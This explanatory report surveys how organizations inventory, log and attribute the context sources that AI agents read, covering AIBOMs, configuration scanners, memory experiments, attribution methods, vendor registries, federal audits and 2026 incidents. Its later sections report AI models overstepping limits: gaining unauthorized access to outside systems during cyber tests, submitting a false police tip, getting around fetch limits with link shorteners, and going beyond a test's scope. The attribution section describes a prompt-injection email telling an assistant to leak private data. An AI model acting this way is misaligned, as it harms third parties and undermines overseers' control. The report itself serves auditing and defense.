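Deductions for missing important fields account for the rest of the difference. The first 20 points are for required fields that describe the AIBOM itself, such as its format and serial number, rather than the model. The generator fills in these fields automatically, so an AIBOM for a model with no documentation would still get all 20 points.

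Only 39.35% of the AIBOMs named any dataset. Nearly all had a description of the model, but just 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, were more than placeholder text. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940. Some publishers surely describe what their models are for, which suggests that the generator doesn't extract this information. Erfan and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to poor documentation, but they didn't check the AIBOMs by hand against the models' pages, so they can't say how much each cause contributes. They also score a wrong dataset name the same as a correct one.

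*AIGen* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy, on a much smaller scale. Its generator uses a language model to write AIBOM entries from a project's files and training records. It produced 124 fields for eight open-source projects. The researchers rated 59% of the fields error-free and another 32% good with minor omissions, a measure similar to precision. They did not measure recall, because the test did not count what the generator should have listed but didn't.

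How much of an inventory can be filled in automatically also depends on who made the model. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large software company in which automatic collection from websites and public interfaces filled 40% of the fields for models from outside the company. Someone would have to ask the supplier for the other 60% or leave them blank.

### Scanners for agents' instructions and tools

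Some scanners find agents' configuration files almost perfectly. In *AgentTorrent*, Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) used a scanner to search 40,901 software projects on GitHub for files that configure six coding agents, including rule files, skills and lists of MCP servers, and found such files in 10,944 projects. A review of the complete file lists of 100 of these projects found 386 configuration files or folders, of which the scanner had found 383, a recall of 99.2%. They estimate the scanner's precision at 99.87%.

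Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the samples, and the researchers had also used Claude Code to develop the search rules, so the agents may have made some of the same mistakes as the scanner. In 200 projects where the scanner had found nothing, the review found one that the scanner had missed. Given the size of that sample, as many as 833 of the 29,955 projects without a match could contain files the scanner missed.

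Still, the result makes sense, because vendors publish where their agents look for these files. The coding agent Cursor, for example, reads .mdc files in its rules folder and ignores a README there. A scanner that follows the published rules finds the same files as the agent. It misses a rule file in the wrong folder, but this hardly matters because the agent doesn't load that file either.

For another part of the same dataset, Baltes and colleagues searched for saved code changes that credit an AI tool. Vendors documented these credits less fully, describing only some of the forms they take, so the researchers had to work out the others from examples. Search rules based on documentation alone would have missed 312,453 of 1,281,628 credited changes, or 24%. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, likewise found that some agents leave so few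 traces that surveys of configuration files miss a substantial share of AI activity.

For MCP servers, the available check measures only precision, not how many tools the scanner missed. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 servers and listed 90,200 tools. In a sample of 100 servers, the researchers found the code behind all 754 listed tools.

A correct list of files can also lead to wrong conclusions about what an agent does. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned the agent configurations in 3,171 repositories. They distinguished three claims: that a declaration exists, that a particular agent program interprets it in a certain way, and that a deployment uses it. The scan established the first, and they consulted documentation for the second. They did not measure the third or the scanner's recall.

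The researchers checked the scanner by writing a second, independent program to look for the same problems. The two programs agreed in 98.7% of the cases that the second could decide, but both wrongly treated permission to use a file-search command as permission to run any program, because that command can launch others. Claude Code's documentation explicitly rules this out, and the researchers had to withdraw 62 findings. If the manufacturer checks its source register with two tools that read the same configuration file, agreement between them would likewise do little to rule out a shared error in interpreting it.

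Kapner and colleagues also found that 24.5% of the setups with MCP configuration named a server's software package without pinning it to a specific version. In these cases, a scanner can correctly list the payment tool's server without identifying the version the agent will start tomorrow.

The scanner estimated how much text each setup always loads, and the median was 1,198 tokens. These estimates come from files, not from measuring what reached a model. A repository also doesn't contain everything that loads, since the vendor supplies the system prompt.

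### Declarations checked against behavior

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) compared what coding agents declared about the customer-support agents they built with what those agents did. The coding agents worked from a simulated company's documents and updated the support agents over six stages as the company's policies changed. Each coding agent also wrote a manifest describing its design. While the finished support agents handled test tickets, the researchers' program intercepted every call to the language model and monitored which files the agents opened.

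The manifests stopped matching the agents they described. Those written by the models 6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 listed prompt files that never reached the language model, and the errors persisted through four consecutive stages. Agents built by three other models made more model calls than their manifests stated. Devanathan and colleagues recommend auditing what an agent does at run time instead of trusting its manifest.

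The benchmark paper reports these mismatches as observations and gives no overall error rate, so it doesn't show how common they are. The mismatches also show how an entry can look correct but be wrong without any dishonesty. For example, if a developer replaced the payments agent's policy file but left the old one in the manifest, both files would exist, and only a record of the model's inputs would show which one the agent had used.

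### Reading that nobody declares

None of these studies measures how many of the web pages, emails or memories an agent reads appear in its inventory. Prado and colleagues excluded even the code that programs load while running. Their results can't be converted into an error rate for the payments agent, but they suggest where a scanner would fail.

Suppose the agent reads 300 emails, 40 web pages, 25 stored memories and five files from a repository in one month, including its rule file and the payment policy. A perfect repository scanner would list only the five files. Its precision would be 100%, but its recall would be 5 ÷ 370, or about 1.4%. Better scanning would not raise recall, because no file in the repository names the other 365 items.

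A log written as the agent reads doesn't depend on such declarations, and its hashes identify the exact text. It therefore avoids the two biggest problems in the Python inventories, undeclared items and missing versions.

A log would not avoid disagreements over names. Prado and colleagues found a JavaScript library that two tools listed under a nickname and a third under its real name. Wang, Wu and colleagues found tools that gave different hashes for what appeared to be the same file. A log could similarly list the supplier's page under a shortened link on Monday and its full address on Tuesday, and a search for one address would miss the entry under the other. The manufacturer would have to choose one form of address and one rule for preparing text before hashing it.

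The developer would also have to decide what belongs in the log. If the developer left out tool descriptions to save space, as Syft leaves out testing tools, an auditor who didn't know this would conclude that the descriptions had never reached the model. Each log should therefore state which routes into the model it covers.

Finally, a log, like Syft's and Trivy's lists, can be empty because the program found no input in the form it expected. If an update to the email tool changed the format of its results, the logger might stop recognizing them, and the log would look as if the agent had read no email. The logger could guard against this by separately counting the tool calls in each run. It would then give a warning if, for example, the agent made twelve successful calls to the email tool but no emails were logged.

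## Experiments on which sources change an agent's behavior

Even a perfect log of the run that paid 4,200 euros into the wrong account would not show which of the items the agent read led to the payment. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) distinguishes between whether a program delivered a stored memory to the model, whether the agent acted on it, and whether it influenced what the agent did. An agent may receive a memory without acting on it. It acts on the memory if one of its actions contains something specific to that memory, even if a capable agent could have worked out the same thing unaided. The memory influences the agent if the agent would have acted differently without it, and finding that out usually takes an experiment.

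In the simplest experiments, researchers give an agent the same tasks with and without one type of source. They have tried this with instruction files, stored memories and old tool results.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A rule file such as AGENTS.md is easy to test because a researcher can delete it and change nothing else. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four pairings of a coding agent and a model. They used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. They also had the agents write their own rule files for both sets.

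Compared with having no file, developer-written files raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4%. Agent-written files lowered it by 2% on the first set and 0.5% on the second. None of these differences was statistically significant. Costs rose more clearly, by 20% to 23% with agent-written files and by up to 19% with developer-written files.

With a file, the agents ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. So the files strongly influenced which commands the agents ran but had little or no influence on whether the agents solved the task. An estimate of how much the manufacturer's payment policy influences the agent would also have to specify an outcome, since the policy might double the number of checks the agent makes without affecting which account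 it pays.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each of three conditions. Claude Code solved 53.3% with no file, 55.6% with AGENTS.md always in context, and 55.6% with a set of reference pages it could open when needed. Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% under the same conditions, respectively. Khatri found that in the near misses, the agents mostly lacked skill rather than information. In one, the agent built the whole optimization the task required but introduced a bug that no description of the project would have prevented.

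One project's file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt and took about 34 minutes. Without it, Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times and took about 45 minutes. The comparison covers five tasks, and Khatri noticed the difference only afterwards, but a warning about slow tests could plausibly lead an agent to run them less often.

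These trials can't rule out modest effects. Khatri estimates that 17 tasks with three attempts each would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an average near zero can also hide a file that helps with some tasks and harms others. If the manufacturer deleted its payment policy and saw no change on a dozen test invoices, it would have little evidence that the policy has no effect.

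### Stored memories

Experiments that remove a single memory have found larger effects. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 coding agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without an assigned goal. The agents explored and wrote what they learned into text files. The researchers then erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and compared the edited agent with an intact copy, using five one-hour runs on each of four goals.

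One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but an agent can make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. An agent that had recorded this built six towers on average. Without the note, it built two, while its scores on the other three goals stayed the same. Another agent took 60 seconds to throw a block onto a high peak. After the researchers erased its note on throwing while jumping, it took 19 minutes. A third agent had wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that note.

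The models' weights stayed the same, so the notes must account for these differences. But the researchers chose which agents and notes to test, so the results show how much a memory can matter, not how much a typical one does.

A memory can also make an agent perform worse when it is drawn from successful experience. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model turn 128 successful purchases on a simulated shopping site into eight written procedures. The eighth was to keep going to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no criteria for what was suitable. On 50 new shopping tasks, removing this procedure raised the number of successes from 7 to 14 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran each condition only once, so these gains are uncertain, but page turns also fell,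 from 421 to 181 and from 559 to 246, which is consistent with removing an instruction to keep turning pages.

In another of their experiments, only the way a model summarized the source material changed. GPT-5.4, which could solve 19 visual puzzles without any memory, wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round. An inventory of the source solutions would have been the same for both memories.

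The way a program presents a memory also affects an agent's behavior. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), customer-service agents that saw their whole memory at every step did better than agents without a memory, but scored 2.8 points lower than agents that received only selected reminders. The old account number might have affected the payments agent more as a reminder just before the payment than as one of 200 notes at the start.

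### Old tool results

An agent can also do worse because it has too much in its context. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, tested this at Microsoft on work much like the manufacturer's. An agent running on GPT-5 had to split 50 hotel bills into lines in an accounting system, each with the right category and amount, until nothing remained unassigned. Each tool call returned a long description of the form on the screen. The researchers compared three setups, keeping all of these results, only the last five, or the last five plus a short summary of earlier ones. They ran the 50 tasks five times in each setup.

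| What stayed in context | Bills completed | Tokens per 50 tasks | Time per 50 tasks | Failures from outdated form data | Failures from stopping too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tool results | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 hours | 34 | 9 |
| The last five | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 hours | 6 | 18 |
| The last five and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 hours | 4 | 3 |

The failures across all 250 attempts in each setup suggest why. With the full history, the agent often relied on an old description of a form it had since changed. Removing old results mostly solved this, but the agent then lost track of how much it still had to do. The summary restored that information. The ranking was the same for travel bills and for meals and gifts.

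The effect appears smaller in a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed 88.0% of the hotel bills with no context removed, 92.0% with pruning, and 94.5% with pruning and a summary. The 88.0% setup lacked the simulated user that answered the agent's questions in the three GPT-5 setups above, so the rise to 92.0% may not be due to pruning alone. Adding the summary increased completion by only 2.5 percentage points.

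An access log would still list form data that the program had removed before the agent's next decision, just as it would still list a policy clause that a summary had dropped. To know what could have influenced the decision, an auditor needs the model's input at the time the decision was made.

### Scoring the parts of one run

These experiments measure average effects over many tasks. An auditor who wants to explain one payment needs context attribution, which scores each part of the context by how much the model's output changes without it. The "result" below can be how often the agent pays the new account in repeated runs, or the probability that the model gives to the payment it made:

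leave-one-out score of a source = result with all sources − result without that source

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe two methods from 2024 that work this way on single answers. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores at lower cost. ContextCite removes many random sets of sentences and fits a simple formula to the results:

result ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

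Each x is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if absent, and the fitted weight w is that sentence's score.

An agent's run is harder to analyze because each step builds on earlier ones. Qian and colleagues therefore reveal the run to the model one step at a time and record how much each step raises the probability of the final action. Within the highest-scoring steps, they then test each sentence by removing it and by showing it alone. In one run, a personal assistant received an email containing an order to ignore its instructions and send out private address data. The method scored the email highest among the steps, and the sentence with the order highest within the email.

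The test used eight runs by the model Llama 3.1 70B, and five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action. The method's first choice was one of those sentences 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out and ContextCite. Eight runs is a very small sample, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, ran a much larger test on 1,349 runs from three existing benchmarks. Leave-one-out ranked the labeled main cause first in 53.7% of runs, compared with 36.9% for revealing the steps in order, the first stage of Qian and colleagues' method. The results varied greatly with the distance between cause and action.

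| What the agent did | Leave-one-out: cause just before the action | Leave-one-out: cause further back | Steps in order: cause just before the action | Steps in order: cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Did something unsafe | 85.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Refused something unsafe | 94.6% | 44.6% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

The two perfect scores are weak evidence because those runs had hardly any other candidates. The payment to a fraudster belongs in the second row, and its cause is probably further back, since the agent read the email before it checked the website and the policy. Leave-one-out found such causes in little more than a third of cases. One likely reason is that agents repeat what they read. If the agent wrote "the supplier has a new account" after reading the email, deleting the email leaves that sentence in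 place.

The labels are also uncertain. A language model helped write and check them. Each run is labeled with one main cause, but Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations, so a method that disagreed with a label was not necessarily wrong.

Having a model read the log and name the cause would be cheaper than running experiments. *TRACE* (2026) does this in a single call, at a sixteenth of the cost of examining each step separately. However, it relies mainly on the agent's stated reasoning, which may not match what caused the action. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that, on a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, the best method that had a model judge the log identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but confirming their answers would still require an experiment.

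### When either of two sources is enough

In the earlier case where the fraudster also changed the supplier's website, either the email or the website alone would have convinced the agent. An auditor reruns the invoice with the false account details in both sources, in each one alone, and in neither. The email also contains the bill, so the auditor removes only the note about the new account. For the website, the auditor restores the old number.

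| Note in the email | False number on the website | Account the agent pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Old | 0 |
| Present | Absent | New | 1 |
| Absent | Present | New | 1 |
| Present | Present | New | 1 |

Removing either false number alone leaves the result at 1, so each source has a leave-one-out score of 1 − 1 = 0.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives:

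note first: the note adds 1, then the website adds 0

website first: the website adds 1, then the note adds 0

Shapley value of each = (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = ½

The two values add up to 1, which is the whole effect. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers back to texts in long contexts, also notes that Shapley values can overcome the limits of leave-one-out.

If the agent pays a new account only when the email and the website agree, removing either one prevents the payment. Leave-one-out therefore gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2, while the Shapley value is again ½ each. Shah tested a simulated case of this kind, in which a failure required two wrong steps. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for an irrelevant one. They sum to about 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91.

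The Shapley value divides the credit sensibly in both cases but doesn't distinguish between them, and the manufacturer needs to know which one applies. If the agent requires both sources to agree, securing either one would have stopped the fraud. If one source is enough, the manufacturer has to secure both. An auditor who suspects two sources should therefore report all four results rather than a single score for each source.

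Copies cause the same problem, though less obviously. Email replies often quote the original message, so the forged note may appear three times in one thread, and deleting one copy would not change the agent's behavior. *Delivered, Not Used* counts identical copies of a memory in the same input as one source. Cloos and colleagues avoided the problem by erasing every mention of a technique.

Removing sources also can't reveal the effect of information the agent never received. For example, if a summary left out the policy's requirement to phone the supplier, the auditor would have to put that requirement back and see whether the agent still paid.

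### Random variation, cost and changed websites

Hosted models' outputs vary from run to run even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together, as Shah explains. In Lodha and colleagues' tests, the share of bills completed had a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points across runs of the same 50 tasks when the program kept only the last five results.

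So an auditor can't rely on a single rerun. Suppose the agent pays the new account in 6 of 10 runs with the note and 4 of 10 without it. That difference could easily arise by chance. With 60 of 100 and 40 of 100, the same difference would be nearly three times its standard error and much more convincing. Even then, the result would describe how the agent tends to behave in this situation, and the agent might still have made the actual payment without the note.

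*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a run to the moment before a decision, replaces the agent's action and lets the run continue five times. As a control, it also continues the run five times with the original action, so that the effect of restarting isn't mistaken for an effect of the change. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes three pairs of replays for each suspect memory. It accepts an edit only if the edit removes the suspected content, preserves the legitimate task and leaves all other inputs unchanged.

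An exact Shapley value requires testing every combination of sources, so each added source doubles the number of combinations. For 20 sources, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The table assumes five runs per combination and 17.5 minutes per run, about the time Lodha and colleagues' agent needed with its full history.

| Method for 20 sources | Runs | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (20 + 1) × 5 = 105 | 31 hours |
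| Shapley value, estimated from 100 random orders | about 9,500 | 116 days |
| Exact Shapley value | 5,242,880 | 174 years |

Running copies in parallel saves time but not model fees, while restarting a run from the middle saves both. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents that a search returned, reuses the logged steps before that point, and reruns only the steps after it. The manufacturer could save more by first searching its snapshots for the false account number. If only the email and the website contain it, testing each of the four combinations 20 times would take 80 runs, or about 23 hours.

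A replay also requires everything the agent read. If the supplier has since corrected its website, a rerun on the live page tests a different situation. The program should give the agent the stored text instead, which is possible only if the company kept content snapshots. Even snapshots of everything the agent read may not be enough, because an agent rerun without the email might open a page it skipped the first time, and no snapshot of that page would exist.

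The tools have to be copies as well, or the test would send another 4,200 euros. Shah's method works only with simulated tools for this reason, and *ReplayRCA* uses an artificial environment in which it can check that every tool result matches the original byte for byte. An accounts department would need someone to build such a copy of its bank, its suppliers' websites and its inbox. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model that made the payment, and testing its successor would not show why the original model made it.

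### When an inventory needs influence estimates

Many uses of an inventory don't require these experiments. For example, after the bank warns about false account numbers on a supplier portal, the manufacturer can find every affected run by searching its access log and snapshots. Checking whether an agent stayed within its permitted sources also takes only a search.

In these cases an influence estimate could even mislead. Suppose one agent read the false number but paid the correct account. The number had no influence on that payment, but the agent may have saved it to memory, where another run could find it next month. The manufacturer should keep the original run on its list of affected runs. If the list is long, the manufacturer can start with the runs that sent money to a new account, since it can look those up without a replay.

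Explaining the missing 4,200 euros requires an influence estimate, because the manufacturer and the supplier may disagree about whether the email or the hacked website caused the loss. The manufacturer also needs an influence estimate to decide which memory to delete after a series of bad payments, though it should test the edited memory on many invoices, not just the one that went wrong.

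## Registries and logs in organizations: products, audits and incidents

Google, Amazon and Microsoft now each offer an agent registry, a catalog of the agents and tools that an organization runs. These products help a company find out which agents it has, but they do not list the emails, web pages and memories that those agents read. Even if the manufacturer bought all three, it would still need its own log to explain the missing 4,200 euros.

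### What the commercial registries list

Google Cloud says its registry has entries for agents, MCP servers, endpoints and skills. An endpoint is a web address, usually for another program's interface, where agents send requests. If the manufacturer ran its payments agent on Google's cloud, the registry could list the agent, the payment tool's server, the bank's interface and the skill for checking a supplier's bank details.

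Some of these entries appear automatically. Google groups a customer's programs into projects, and the registry finds supported agents and MCP servers in the one project that the customer chooses as its "governance project". According to Google Cloud, the customer has to manually register anything that runs in another project, on another provider's cloud or in its own data center. The customer also has to enter the endpoints and any skills that it wrote itself.

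Manual entries can be incomplete or wrong. A developer can register an MCP server without specifying its tools. If a developer registers an endpoint with the setting meant for agents, the registry lists it as an agent, and the company's rules for endpoints may not apply to it. Someone can also delete an agent's entry without switching off the agent, which could then keep paying invoices without appearing in the registry.

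Amazon's registry adds a review step. In the April preview from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), a team can type in a record or give the address of a running agent or MCP server, and the registry copies the tool descriptions and other details from that address. Curators approve or reject each record and mark those no longer in use. By late August, the API documented by AWS (2026) also managed automatic detection of resources.

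The review gives the curator a chance to notice a suspicious tool description before other teams start using the server. But MCP allows a server to change its descriptions later, so the approval applies only to the text the curator saw.

Amazon also comes closest to offering a source register. AWS's *Key capabilities* describes custom records for resources such as databases and knowledge bases, which are collections of documents that an agent can search. The manufacturer could create one record for its policy repository and another for the memory store, each with fields for the owner and everyone who can write to it. It would have to design those fields itself, whereas Amazon checks agent and MCP server records against published formats.

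Microsoft (2025) introduced its registry as a "single source of truth" about an organization's agents, but said it would add "shadow agents", which employees use without approval, at a later date. Microsoft says that its own agents and those that customers build with Copilot Studio appear automatically. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would also find agents running on employees' Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw, with plans to add others such as Claude Code. An unapproved agent is therefore visible only if Microsoft's tools can already recognize that kind of agent.

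A preview feature from Microsoft imports agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and the data company Databricks. For the Amazon and Google platforms, the administrator has to enter the region where the agents run, so an agent that a developer started in another region will not appear. The administrator has to start each import manually, although Microsoft plans to add a schedule. The registry displays the date of the last import.

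The import also requires powerful credentials. For Amazon's platform, these include permission to run and delete agents as well as list them. Connecting a registry to four platforms this way gives a company a better overview, but an attacker who broke into the registry might also be able to tamper with the agents it lists.

| Registry | What it lists | What it finds automatically | What people have to do | Closest entry to a context source |
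|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Agents, MCP servers, endpoints, skills | Supported agents and MCP servers in one project; Google's own skills | Register everything outside that project, all endpoints and the company's own skills | The address of an endpoint |
| Amazon | Agents, MCP servers, skills, custom resources | Details from an address that someone supplies; since August 2026, some resources | Enter other records and approve or reject them | A custom record for a database or document collection |
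| Microsoft | Agents | Microsoft's own agents, Copilot Studio agents and some agents on Windows computers | Connect other companies' platforms and start each import | Files that users upload to an agent |

The last entry in the table comes from a feature that lets users give an agent up to 20 files as background knowledge. Microsoft stores the files in a container that administrators can see. If a clerk uploaded the payment policy, an administrator could find the file there, but its presence would not show whether the agent had consulted it before a particular payment.

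The three registries mainly list agents and the connections through which text can reach them. None has a standard entry type for an individual email, web page or memory, so they record less than a source register would. A company could itself add the missing sources to Amazon's registry.

Google also sells a gateway that passes requests between agents, MCP servers and outside endpoints. Before forwarding a request, the gateway checks Google's registry and applies the customer's access rules. Employees therefore have a reason to keep the registry up to date, because a missing or misfiled entry can interfere with their work. The gateway would not have stopped the forged notice, however, because the notice arrived in an inbox that the payments agent was supposed to read.

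Agents can also search some of these registries for tools, and Amazon's is available as an MCP server. An agent that searches a registry reads the descriptions in it before choosing a tool, so the registry is another context source, and a complete log would include those searches.

### A context service with an identifier

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, offers a service that works with the text itself. Salesforce's *Agentic Context* describes how it prepares material for an agent each time a customer sends a message:

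1. The agent asks for context about this customer.
2. The service collects recent messages, summaries of earlier sessions, stored memories and profile data.
3. It removes anything that this agent may not see.
4. It returns the rest as text for the model, with each entry labeled by type of source.
5. It attaches a unique identifier to the whole package, for tracing and debugging.

Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop's agent in March that she is moving to Lyon, and the service stores this as a memory. In November the agent sends her new table to Lyon, although she never moved. If the shop's program saved the identifier with the order, an employee could trace the wrong delivery back to the text the agent had received. Without the identifier, the employee would have to match times in two systems, which is unreliable when many customers write at once.

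The identifier helps only as long as somebody keeps the text it refers to. The labels are also broad. A memory about Lyon would come under "Profile", along with other facts and preferences, and the employee could not trace it to the conversation in March from that label alone. The service can identify only what it supplies, so if the payments agent got its memories from the service but opened its email with a different tool, the identifier would cover the old account number but not the forged notice.

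### Audits of an older kind of inventory

Surveys can show how many organizations believe they have an inventory of their agents, but audits are better evidence of how good those inventories are. US federal agencies offer a precedent, as they have had to list their uses of AI since before agents were common. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined these lists in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

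GAO reviewed 23 civilian agencies. Three reported that they did not use AI, and the other 20 listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of those 20 provided comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out required facts, such as whether a project was in planning or in use. Two inventories included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI.

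The 75% is the share of inventories with at least one fault, and the share of faulty entries could be much lower. The 20 agencies listed an average of 60 uses each. If every inventory had exactly 60 entries, and each entry independently had a 2.3% chance of being faulty, then:

share of inventories with a fault = 1 − 0.977⁶⁰ ≈ 75%

In practice the faults were probably more concentrated, since an agency that left out a required field may have done so for all its entries. But the calculation shows how hard it is to keep even a short list free of mistakes. The payments agent in the earlier example read 370 items in a month, more than six times the number of entries in the average federal inventory.

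The audit is also better evidence of the inventories' accuracy than of their coverage. GAO compared the inventories with the government's instructions, which would reveal an empty field. It had no independent list of the agencies' AI uses, so it could not calculate how many the inventories omitted entirely.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, and its notes from 2024 list all 15 recommendations as still open. Three departments had submitted newer inventories by then. The Department of Homeland Security's still had gaps, the Department of Veterans Affairs' lacked required information, and the Department of Transportation's followed the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. These notes are two years old, and the agencies may have improved their inventories since.

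A more recent review concerns the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and supports small companies. MeriTalk reports in *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure GAO warns* that the agency published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, although the law required one every year. It published its first, with seven uses, in March 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency had an internal inventory in 2024 but kept it private because of missing documentation and staff turnover. In April 2026 the agency was still revising its policies.

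Staff turnover could easily cause the same problem at the manufacturer. If the employee who administers the payments agent leaves, nobody else may know why the register lists a certain memory store or whether the agent still uses it.

Missing inventories can also affect later audits. For a 2025 report on generative AI, GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using it and reviewed the inventories of 11, since the twelfth, the Department of Defense, doesn't have to submit one. This was a reasonable way to learn about known projects, but GAO could not have selected an agency that had reported nothing. An auditor who picks agents from a company's registry will also miss unregistered ones.

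The federal figures are a useful base rate for the parts of a source register that people have to maintain, such as owners and access rights. They are less relevant to an access log, which a program writes.

### Incidents that tested the records

Automatic logs have their own problems. In several incidents in 2026, a company had a record of something for months without knowing about it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through records of the company's own tests, in which Claude models had to break into simulated computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet, and in some runs they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic looked for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model received and did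 during a run. It chose the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents.

That selection was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across another set of runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

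Anthropic's source register was wrong about which runs could reach the internet, so its first search missed the runs where the mistake mattered. It could correct the error months later only because its snapshots included transcripts of runs that had seemed irrelevant. A company that saved such transcripts only for agents with known web access would have had no detailed logs of the missed runs to search. In the wider search, the first scan could still miss a visit that left no recognizable address, and a Claude model reviewing a transcript might overlook what another Claude model had overlooked during the run.

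In another incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on 18 July through the form on a police web page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had never acted on the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

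The two sets of records agreed, which is good evidence that Anthropic's log was accurate. But it took 72 days for anyone at Anthropic to notice the entry, and another nine for the police to hear about it. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticized the company for the delay. A faster response would have required a program that checked the log as it grew and alerted someone when a model submitted a form on a real website.

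Such an alert can be hard to write. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which describes the company's report. An alert based on the same list might therefore have missed the false tip.

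Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also covers other cases, all of which the company considers to have had minimal impact. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A shortened link forwards the visitor to a page at a different address, so a log that records only the requested address will show the shortening service's address and not that of the page the model read. This is a practical reason to log the address that finally answered and to check it, as well as the first, against the list of permitted sites.

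A log can also miss a read altogether. In 2025, security researchers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, sometimes summarized a file without recording the access in the audit log. For an investigator, such a gap is worse than a log that nobody has checked. Anthropic could still find the false tip after ten weeks, but a company that suspected an employee of using Copilot to read a confidential file might have searched the log, found nothing and wrongly cleared the employee. Microsoft fixed the fault, but the fix can't restore the missing entries.

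### Restricting sources instead of listing them

An organization can also reduce the number of sources an agent may read, which leaves less to record. AI developers have recently done this for models still in training or testing. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). OpenAI no longer lets its most advanced models use the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of its safety measures, describes keeping models in closed-off environments, or sandboxes, while the company researches them.

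The UK government's AI Security Institute has also changed its practice. It used to enable internet access by default when it tested models' hacking skills, but stopped after Claude Mythos 5, in 9 of 43 runs, went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

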